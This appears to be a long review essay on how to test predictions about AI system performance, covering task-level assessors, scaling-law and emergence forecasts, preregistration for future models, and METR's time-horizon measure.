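In this study, GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to grade the answers, and was one of the systems tested. Its results were the easiest to predict. An error that affects both its ratings and its grades could make the predictions look better than they are. The effect is probably small, because ratings by DeepSeek-V3 gave similar predictive power and a manual check found that 98 of 100 grades were correct. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses the scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, but doesn't test the accuracy figures.

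### Random splits and held-out benchmarks

All three studies found that predictions got worse when the test questions came from a different source than the fitting data. A random split puts questions from every benchmark into both the fitting data and the test data, so an assessor can do well by identifying which benchmark a question comes from. GPT-4o solved 99% of the date-arithmetic questions and 27% of the chemistry questions. An assessor that learned only this difference would rank most date questions above most chemistry questions, but it could not predict which chemistry questions GPT-4o can solve.

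Recognising the benchmark could account for most of the random forest's advantage over guessing. Zhou and colleagues published GPT-4o's accuracy on each of the 20 benchmarks. If the benchmarks were equal in size, an assessor that always predicted GPT-4o's average accuracy on the task's benchmark would be well calibrated and have an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with the forest's 0.88. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in size. The paper's simplest baseline is the system's overall average accuracy, which has an AUROC of 0.5. For random splits, the average for each benchmark would be a much better baseline.

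An assessor can't learn the average for a benchmark that is missing from its fitting data, so I find the 0.75 on held-out benchmarks more impressive than the 0.84 on random questions. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the forest on random questions but fell to 0.79 on held-out tasks, and an assessor based on word embeddings fell to 0.74. On held-out benchmarks, both dropped considerably more than the forest did.

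The evidence that an assessor works on new benchmarks consists of 20 observations, one per benchmark, even though the benchmarks contain thousands of questions. The effective number may be smaller, because the 20 benchmarks came from only nine papers, and benchmarks from the same paper may share a format or a source of questions. Holding out all the benchmarks from one paper at a time would be a stricter test.

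Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy partly to gaps in the fitting data, because some benchmarks combine demands in ways that rarely occur in the others. They expect an assessor fitted to a fuller range of demands to predict new benchmarks as well as the current assessor predicts random questions. One could test this by registering the prediction and then collecting new benchmarks whose demands the fitting data already cover. If accuracy still fell, gaps in the range of demands could not be the main reason.

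A random split is still the right test for some claims. A firm that will keep giving a system the same kind of tax question can divide its past questions at random. But if the firm wants to use the assessor for employment law next year, it should hold out an entire field of law from the training data.

### Tasks that users will bring

Benchmark records can show whether success is predictable across known sets of tasks, but not how well an assessor will do on the tasks that users bring. Holding out whole benchmarks doesn't solve this, because the held-out tasks are still benchmark tasks. Zhou and colleagues note in the supplement to their paper that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people do with a language model, and that real problems in the same field may be easier or harder than those in the benchmark.

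The selection of questions widens this gap. Zhou and colleagues accepted only benchmarks with objective answers and left out tasks that require long passages of text. They started with 21,996 questions and removed more than a quarter, mainly because GPT-4o rated them as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, or because two automatic graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This filtering is sensible for reducing noise, but users often ask ambiguous questions, and an assessor trained without any may be badly wrong about them. The language models also answered without tools, and all of them predate the March 2025 preprint.

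A firm can test an assessor on its own tasks at little extra cost. It freezes the assessor, takes a random sample of incoming tasks, records the assessor's estimates, and only then runs the AI system and grades the results. Every estimate is outcome-blind because it is recorded before the outcome exists. The natural baseline is the system's average success rate for each kind of task.

Testing the assessor becomes harder once the firm uses it to reject tasks, because the firm no longer learns whether the system would have succeeded on them. Suppose the assessor rejects 4,000 of 10,000 tasks in a month. The firm can measure how often the system fails on the accepted tasks, but not how many tasks the assessor rejected needlessly. To estimate that number, the firm can run the system on a random 200 of the rejected tasks and have an employee check the answers before anyone uses them. If 90 are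 correct, the system would have succeeded on about 1,800 of the 4,000 rejected tasks.

### Tasks that measure ability and tasks that test a prediction

Running a system on thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers look for small sets that measure its ability almost as well. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In a common version, a system with ability θ solves a question of difficulty b with probability

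P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply success depends on ability. The Fisher information of the question, which measures how much one answer helps to estimate θ, is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question's Fisher information is largest when P is 50%. One question that the system has a 50% chance of solving gives about as much information as five that it has a 95% chance of solving, if a is the same. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo describe metabench, which chose questions from six benchmarks by their Fisher information. The small set predicted total scores on those benchmarks accurately.

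Such a set is poorly suited to testing an assessor, because selecting tasks by information leaves out those the system is almost certain to solve, and an assessor is most useful to a user when it identifies those tasks. If an assessor predicts a 95% chance of success on a group of tasks, the evaluator should draw new tasks from that group. An evaluator who draws 60 tasks and rejects the prediction if the system fails seven or more has a 3% chance of rejecting it if the true success rate is 95%, and a 97% chance if the true rate is 80%.

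Comparing two assessors requires tasks on which they disagree, such as the one in the preprint's example. A rule that compared the task's total demand of 5 with the system's total ability of 9 would predict success, while the rule that looks for a single unmet demand predicts failure. If one assessor gives such tasks a 90% chance of success and another gives them 30%, ten tasks will usually be enough to tell which is closer. Tasks to which both give 50% don't help with this comparison, even though they might be the most informative about the system's ability.

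The evaluator should write or collect new tasks of this kind. The short questions that misled the assessor in PredictaBoard can serve as a guide, but their outcomes are public, so anyone could adjust an assessor to predict them correctly.

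## Forecasting the result of a training run

An assessor predicts how an existing AI system will do on new tasks. A developer planning a larger language model wants a forecast before the model exists, because training it may take months and cost a great deal. The usual method is to train several small models, fit a curve to their results and extend the curve to the planned size. The finished training run then provides the test observation. The forecast is easy to make outcome-blind because nobody can see the outcome in advance, but each run supplies only one outcome.

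Forecasters usually describe the size of a run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. They most often predict the loss, which is the average log score of the model's predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not train on. A lower loss is better.

### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of this kind. One was for GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. The equation was

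L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above c by the same factor. Suppose three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5. These figures imply that c is 2.0 and that a model with 10,000 times the compute of the third will reach about 2.03. If the third loss had been 2.6, the forecast would have been 2.34. A 4% change in one small run would have moved the forecast by 15%.

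OpenAI fitted its curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. OpenAI registered it before training ended, using only information available before training began. The fitted models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the equation was

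−(mean of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The equation can't use a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, judged by the smaller models' results.

The equation also uses the average logarithm of the pass rate, which differs from an ordinary benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms of the two rates and converting back gives 30%. GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67% therefore can't confirm or refute the forecast.

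OpenAI calls both forecasts accurate but doesn't report how large the errors were. It shows a graph for the third-easiest group of problems and reports that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

It also describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the bet's actual result may suggest the opposite. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

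The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, has since published a preregistered loss forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the training run's compute.

### Why one run is one observation

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval results covered about 150 problems, but all the answers came from one training run. The run is the unit of replication, so OpenAI tested its forecasting method once. Anything in the run that made GPT-4 unusually good at programming would have raised its pass rates in all six groups of problems, so the groups are not six independent tests.

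With small models, researchers can measure how much runs of the same recipe differ. A random seed is the number that determines a model's initial weights and often the order of its training text. Runs that differ only in their seeds are replicates, and the spread of their results shows how much of a forecast's error could be due to chance.

A poor forecasting method has a good chance of passing a test on a single training run. If a method comes within its stated tolerance only half the time, testing it on five independent runs reduces its chance of passing every time to about 3%.

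Developers can also influence the outcome they forecast. OpenAI used its forecasts partly to increase confidence in the training run. If the loss rises above the forecast, engineers will look for a fault and may restart the run from an earlier point. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the finished run more likely to match the forecast. A preregistration should therefore state how the evaluator will count restarts and abandoned runs.

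### Why a smooth loss need not give predictable scores

The loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them may matter for a given task. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ten might be the results of sums. Suppose one model lowers its loss by 2 on each of those ten tokens and not at all on the others, while another lowers its loss by about 0.02 on each of the other 990 only. Average loss falls by about 0.02 for both models, but only the first has become better at arithmetic.

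In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same sources. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on tests of common sense and reasoning. Publicly available models with the same average loss could also differ in their task scores. To address this, they give tokens different weights, which they fit to the scores of existing models.

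A benchmark's scoring rule can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. As the chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. A developer whose small models all get 80% of steps right sees scores near zero and has almost no trend to extend.

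### How often extrapolation to task scores works

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Task scores had a close linear relationship with the transformed loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, showed no trend or got worse as the loss improved.

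The 39% describes how well one kind of curve fits existing runs, not the share of forecasts that came true. A sudden jump may follow an S-shaped curve that someone could have predicted, and a task whose results have fit a straight line well so far may depart from it in the next, larger run.

Changes in the experiment also changed the result. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. The researchers excluded another task because one version of the testing software contained wrong answers. On a reading task, measuring the loss on program code instead of web text reversed which of two training collections appeared better.

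A later study gives better evidence about forecasting because it held out the larger runs. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

With A and α fitted separately for each of 12 benchmarks, the equation predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A more flexible curve had an average error of 2.5 points, but each equation was more accurate on six benchmarks, so it remains unclear which is better.

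This success conflicts less with the findings of Lourie and colleagues than it may seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and their factor of 6.7 is much smaller than the factor of 1,000 for GPT-4. They also chose their equation partly because of a pattern they noticed in preliminary exploration. The test is fully independent only if that exploration left out the larger runs.

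For benchmarks on which small models score near zero, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the questions easier by a controlled amount. In one version, a stronger model that has the worked solution influences each token of the answer, and a number H sets the strength of its influence. The researchers measure accuracy at many values of H and fit one S-shaped curve to

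β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

so that a stronger hint has an effect similar to more compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without hints.

In a test on Marin's Delphi models, the method predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using only models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. A curve fitted only to those smaller models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. The test was retrospective because the largest model already existed.

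The curve without hints is sometimes a very weak baseline. For one family of models, it predicted a score close to 100% when the true score was 12%. A forecast that repeated the small models' near-zero scores would have been off by only about 12 points. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points, so it beats this baseline too, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

When van Adrichem and colleagues used one seed for each amount of compute, their mean error over nine forecasts was 10.2 points, compared with 3.3 points when they averaged over several seeds. The extra seeds improved the data used for fitting, but all nine forecasts were for the same largest model, which had only one seed.

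A range around the forecast would help a developer judge the risk, but the usual formulas for it assume that the curve has the right shape. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that, at larger amounts of compute, standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should.

### Forecasting when an ability appears

Some abilities appear abruptly during training, which researchers call emergence. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to predict when this will happen in each individual run. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, who used one consumer graphics card.

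The ability is induction, which means continuing a repeated passage by copying what followed it the first time. If a text has mentioned "Zorbel Quint", a model with this ability predicts "Quint" when "Zorbel" appears again. The internal signal comes from a previous-token head, a component that attends to the token just before the current one. Earlier research had found that these heads form before induction does. Howe's rule raises an alarm when the score for previous-token attention in the model's first layer reaches 0.10.

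Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm that forecast it came a median of 975 steps earlier. The rank correlation between the timing of the alarm and of induction was 0.977. A rule based on the training loss did just as well on rank correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting a change already under way. Forecasts of timing need to be scored on how early they come as well as how accurate they are.

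Howe used 15 of the seeds to set an interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the outcomes of all the other 15. Predicting the same time for every seed would require an interval about 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs. But a developer can make that simpler prediction before training starts, while Howe's alarm comes after about 85% of the wait.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction. Ten saw text without repetition and five had only one layer. None triggered the alarm. He then froze the rule and registered two tests on new runs:

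| Change from the original runs | Outcomes inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The forecasts were blind by Howe's account, and he recorded them in his own public code repository rather than with a third party.

Howe next tried to make the rule fail by building a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. As he had predicted, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Requiring early signs of copying at the same time as the internal signal removed these false alarms. The combined rule gave no false alarms across all 33 runs in which induction could not appear, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 9%. This limit applies only to runs like those 33.

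The fixed interval failed when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, made the gap between warning and emergence 2.27 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that emergence came at about 1.19 times the step number of the warning. He registered a prediction that emergence would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times that number, and all five outcomes at a new learning rate fell within this range.

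This third test was easier to pass. For an alarm at step 5,500, the new interval runs from about 6,100 to 7,480, more than four times as wide as the old one. A rule that covers only 70% of outcomes would still get five out of five 17% of the time.

Several of Howe's other predictions also failed. He had expected the internal signal to appear in the runs without repetition, but it didn't. He had also expected it to beat the loss on rank correlation, but the two tied. In separate experiments on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, one signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a registered follow-up, it turned out to be mostly detecting a change the experimenter had made to the training.

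### From small models to frontier models

A researcher can retrain a two-layer model 30 times under different conditions, but nobody does this with a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, because each additional seed would cost as much as the original run. Howe's interval and false-alarm rate were therefore measured on small models. Applying them to a frontier model assumes that the signal, the gap and the variation between runs carry over. Training a thousand more small models would not test that assumption.

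Howe acknowledges that the result does not show that the method works on frontier models. Most worrying abilities have no known precursor like the previous-token head. Developers also lack large models that cannot acquire a given ability, so they cannot measure false alarms. Public models are of limited help because they usually include only one training run per configuration. The five series of Pythia models that Howe examined all acquired induction at about the same point in training, so there was no variation between seeds to predict.

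A developer can test the forecasting method at intermediate sizes before the final run. Ten runs with different seeds, each using a hundredth of the planned compute, add 10% to the compute needed for the final run, and three runs at a tenth add 30%. If the method predicts the results of these runs from much smaller models, it has passed a test of extrapolation with several runs at each predicted size. If its errors grow with each increase in size, the developer should expect a larger error in the final run. A jump in the results that occurs only above the largest intermediate size would still go unnoticed until the final run.

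## Testing predictions on models not yet released

People outside the large developers can't order a training run to test a forecast, but they can wait for somebody else to release a new model. If they register their prediction before the release, readers can also be confident that they hadn't already seen the result. A psychologist can register a prediction before any data exist, because nobody has yet questioned the volunteers. A released language model, however, is open to anyone with an account. A researcher can run a hundred versions of a test on it in an afternoon, keep the one that gives the desired result, and then register a "prediction" of that result. The registration date would be genuine, but outsiders couldn't tell that the researcher had already seen the outcome.

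### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. They are mainly concerned with scientists who use language models to label data and who p-hack, meaning that they try one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. The same protocol suits predictions about the models themselves:

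1. The researcher tries out prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher publicly registers the finished procedure, with a rule for which future models count.
3. Some company releases the first model that meets the rule.
4. The researcher runs the procedure on that model, without changes, and reports the result.

For example, someone might believe that coding agents fail more often when a task involves many files. They could fit a formula to the failure rates of today's agents, register the rates it predicts on 200 listed tasks, and run those tasks on the next agent that qualifies.

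The rule for which models are eligible needs the most care. If the rule is only "the next major model", a researcher who dislikes the first result can call that release minor and wait for another. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria that a stranger could apply to any new release, such as named model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, plus a rule for families that don't exist yet. Their registration covered general conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small and special-purpose versions.

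The registration also has to fix:

- the exact prompts and sampling settings, and whether the model receives items singly or in batches;
- the data set, its version and the number of items;
- the quantity to calculate, as a formula, and the statistical test;
- what makes an output invalid, and what happens to it (Thomas and colleagues rerun it once with the same settings, then drop it);
- when to abandon a model and move to the next one (they do so if more than half of its outputs are invalid).

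The last two rules can affect the result. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced no usable results in their study. Without an abandonment rule, a researcher could decide what to do about such a model after seeing the next one's results. The highest rate on one of their tasks, published as 62.90%, must have been 39 out of 62, because no other fraction with a denominator from 50 to 100 rounds to that figure. The other 38 of the model's 100 answers were therefore invalid.

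### How often tuned results carried over

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues needed findings they knew were false. In one task, a language model labelled 100 peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public language models were widely available, so presumably AI wrote none of them. In the other task, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

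They ran 20 models in 11 configurations, or combinations of prompt and settings. Some configurations were neutral, while others nudged the model, for example by suggesting that polished wording could be a sign of AI. A false finding meant labelling at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or choosing the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration gave a false finding on the next model released. It failed to do so in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. Their published results also show how common false findings were overall:

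| Task | False findings among all usable results | False findings that recurred on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

On the diaries, a configuration that had just produced a false finding was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model. The protocol is meant to achieve this, but the result also suggests that many of these findings were due to chance. A coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads 31% of the time. A one-sided significance test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 findings reached that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the protocol handles a prompt that strongly biases every model. The reviews are a somewhat better test, because false findings recurred there at more than twice the overall rate.

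Thomas and colleagues also considered a more strategic researcher, who registers the configuration with the highest rate on the latest model or the one that has worked most often so far. At least 60% of the false findings still failed to carry over to the next model. Real effects carried over more often. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, they detected the effect on the next model about as often as in a second run of the same model.

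The protocol for the prospective part of the study was registered on the public site AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify. Seven configurations had given a false finding on the model before it, GPT-5.4, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. All seven results come from one pair of models, so they are much weaker evidence than seven independent trials. The registration's list of earlier models omitted GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had already released it. If GPT-5.3 Chat is used as the earlier model instead, none of the five configurations that gave a false finding on it did so on Grok 4.20, so adding GPT-5.4 did not make the result look better.

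Researchers still need to register a prediction when they test it on a newer model. Four of the six models released after 25 March gave a false finding in at least one configuration, so anyone free to search configurations would probably have found one. Registration can also be abused, because a dishonest researcher could register twenty predictions privately and publish only the one that came true. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and another registry, OSF, publishes registrations after a set period, which makes this harder but not impossible.

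### When the next model comes from the same developer

Successive models often share training data and methods, so the next release is not an independent sample. When Thomas and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for each developer, at least half of the false findings failed to carry over in every case, though the samples were small.

Their study included two pairs of consecutive releases from the same developer (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.3 Chat and GPT-5.4). Across both tasks, 7 of the 11 false findings recurred within these pairs, compared with 11 of 56 when the next model came from a different developer. Two pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the difference is in the expected direction. The two Claude models still differed when given reviews in batches of ten, with Opus 4.6 labelling 3% of them as AI and Sonnet 4.6 labelling 13%.

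This dependence helps make prediction possible. It also makes the simplest baseline, "the same as the last version", harder to beat, and OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat it on average. Several successful predictions also provide less evidence than they would if the releases were independent. By the design-effect formula for paraphrased prompts, five releases whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent releases.

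Including several developers also shortens the wait. With all four, a researcher who registered predictions on a random day would have waited a median of 10 days and an average of 14.5. OpenAI's eligible models alone were up to 98 days apart. A company that wants to predict the next version of the one chatbot it uses still has to wait for that version.

Registering predictions before a model's release doesn't stop people with access to the model from checking the outcomes first. xAI, for example, had almost certainly been running Grok 4.20 internally by 25 March. A developer's forecast about its own model needs to be about outcomes that don't exist yet even inside the company, such as conversations with the public.

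### Fitting on earlier models and testing on later ones

A time-based split avoids the wait for new models. The researcher fits a predictive model to AI models released before some date and tests it on those released afterwards. A random split would make the test easier, because it puts models from the same month, with the same recent training methods, in both the training and test data.

Observational scaling, which Ruan and colleagues studied in 2024, provides many models for such tests because the researcher collects the scores of public models from many companies instead of training a series of models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few weighted sums of the scores can describe most of the differences between models. The researcher uses these sums as estimates of underlying abilities and relates them to training compute or to scores on a further task.

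Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that three such sums explained about 95% of the variation across six benchmarks, but only one of them clearly rose with compute. For their main forecasts they predicted each benchmark separately, and they predicted a boundary rather than an average. The boundary is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed:

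q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute used to train the base model, excluding any fine-tuning. The curve rises from y₀ towards y₀ + L, while a and β determine where it rises and how steeply. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the fitted boundary is 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark.

The study divided models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. It fitted the boundary on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, using only amounts of compute found in both periods. The tests therefore show whether the boundary holds for newer models, but not whether it extends to larger ones.

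The coverage error is the share of new models at or below the boundary, minus 98%. It stayed within 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. The mean absolute error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignores compute. An error this low does not on its own show that a boundary is useful, because a boundary set at a score of 100% for every model would cover all of them and have a coverage error of exactly 2 points.

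Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the pinball loss, which penalises a boundary that is needlessly high. For a model with score y, apart from a slight smoothing, it is

0.98 × (y − q) if y is above the boundary, and 0.02 × (q − y) if it is below

If the average score were 40%, a boundary of 100% would have a loss of 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. The fitted curve's average loss on later models was 0.0049, compared with 0.0062 for the boundary that ignores compute and 0.0050 for a simple step function. Taking compute into account clearly lowers the loss, but the exact shape of the curve matters little.

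The boundary failed mainly on mathematics, where later models exceeded it more often than they should have. Zhang and colleagues use a separate equation to estimate that the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the MATH problems between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of this rise may come from training small models with more compute, which the main curve allows for. Even so, three tests that each cover only the next period can't establish that a boundary will hold for two years.

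The researchers also evaluated 2,400 more models that were not on the leaderboard and were released up to March 2026. The old boundary still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. A boundary that was much too high would also have passed this check.

Researchers who split models by release date can still see the later models' scores before settling on a prediction. All the scores for the split existed when Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of curve, and they chose theirs partly because it did well on the later models. Many leaderboard models also share a base model, and models fine-tuned from the same base can fall on both sides of the date. For mathematics, the researchers addressed this by examining models from new families separately. Registering the curve now and checking it against next year's families would be a stronger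 test.

### Predicting a score from a description of the task

The outcome can also be new because nobody has published it yet, even if the AI system is old. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a written description of a task and asked what score GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved on it. A description covers details such as the question type, the number of answer options and the prompting method. They collected 2,290 such scores from published papers.

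Leakage was the main danger, since GPT-5 might have seen the papers in training or found them online. Park and colleagues removed data set names and results from the descriptions. When people checked 60 of them, one failed the check for names and none revealed the score. The researchers tested GPT-5 separately on results published after its training data ended. After an audit found that about 70% of the source papers had become identifiable, they stopped using GPT-5's built-in web search for the main data and built a search tool that excluded those papers.

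For a prospective test, they collected papers as they appeared between 5 and 23 September 2025 and made predictions before outside search engines had indexed them. They allowed web search here but discarded any prediction if the search had retrieved the paper. This gave 79 results from 52 papers. The average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average of the 79 results. That baseline is slightly too strong, because a forecaster wouldn't know the average in advance. On the 23 predictions that GPT-5 rated more likely right than wrong, the average error was 9.3 points.

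The descriptions could still leak the results. GPT-5-mini wrote them from the finished papers, and Park and colleagues gave it the score so that it could identify the right experiment. Each description covers the task's difficulty, and a model that has seen a score of 6% may describe the task as harder than it otherwise would, even without mentioning a number. The prospective set went through the same process. A cleaner test would use descriptions that people write before anyone runs the experiment, which is also how a benchmark designer would use the method.

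Predictions with an error of 14 points are too inaccurate to replace an experiment, but they may help a designer decide which of several benchmarks to build first. The study doesn't show that GPT-5 can predict how later models will perform, because it varied the task but used only two old models.

Published scores are also a selected sample. Suppose GPT-4o's scores on draft benchmarks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and researchers publish only the benchmarks on which it scores below 70%, because the others seem too easy. The published scores average 35%, while the scores on all drafts average 50%. A predictive model fitted to the published scores will tend to predict scores that are too low for new drafts, and testing it on more published scores won't reveal the error. An evaluator can avoid this by listing the tasks in advance and reporting every result.

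### Public and internal registration

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded eleven forecasts about new models on 25 May 2026, but only internally. Most concern how models behave with people who are grieving, lonely or burnt out. A central measure is advice restraint, a score from 1 to 10 for not rushing to give advice to someone who wants to be heard.

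Huang and colleagues write that they made the forecasts before collecting any data on the models. They predicted that GPT-5.5 would score between 5.5 and 7.5. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 a month earlier, and the researchers used it in the same study to play the user. They may well not have scored it by then, but nobody outside the team can check. The forecast for Claude Opus 4.8 is easier to trust, since Anthropic released that model two days after the forecast's recorded date. It predicts a score between 6.8 and 8.2 but counts as wrong only if the score is above 8.5 or below 6.5, so a score of 8.3 would make the forecast neither right nor wrong.

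Some of the forecasts are hard to refute. One predicts a score of 5.0 to 7.0 if the developer continues its usual training for helpfulness, and 7.5 to 9.0 if it trains explicitly against flattery. Outsiders seldom know which training a developer used, and the two ranges together cover most plausible scores.

Huang and colleagues list all eleven forecasts as open and promise the outcomes in the paper's final version, which they expected between August and October 2026. But two of the forecasts, for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, seem to have failed already, unless they were about other versions of those models. They count as wrong if advice restraint does not fall from the previous generation. Elsewhere in the paper, GLM-5 scores 1.66 points higher than GLM-4.5-Air, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 0.30 higher than DeepSeek-V3.2. To their credit, the researchers kept the Opus 4.8 forecast as written after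 corrected data overturned the reasoning behind it.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such internal records preregistration. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses the word for predictions saved in the project's own files, and discloses this. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reserves the word for public records kept by a third party. Both publish a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) points out that a hash published afterwards shows that a file is unchanged, but not when its owner froze it.

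Posting a hash of the forecast on a public site before the model's release would prove that the forecast existed by then without revealing it. If the model is already out, the date of the post can't show what the forecaster had already tried on the model before writing the prediction down.

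## Forecasts of how long a task AI agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit research organisation, estimates the length of the software tasks that each new AI agent can complete. Its estimates have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend the trend to predict when agents will be able to do a week's or a month's work. This is one of the best-known predictions about unreleased models.

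The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how fast the agent is. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) warns that people often mistake the measure for how long an agent can work on its own.

### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), and one of the longest asks for custom graphics-card code to speed up a trading program (8 hours). Software professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which can be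 written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, if the 50% horizon h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes and the agent has a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

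The method supports two kinds of prediction, which need different test data. The curve predicts how often an existing agent will succeed on new tasks of a given length. The trend predicts the horizons of later agents. The trend could continue exactly as forecast even if the curve badly mispredicted success rates on, say, two-hour accounting tasks.

### Success on a new task

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) tested the curve on unseen tasks. The tasks come in families of similar items, so METR left out one family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. Predictions were best when all agents shared one value of β.

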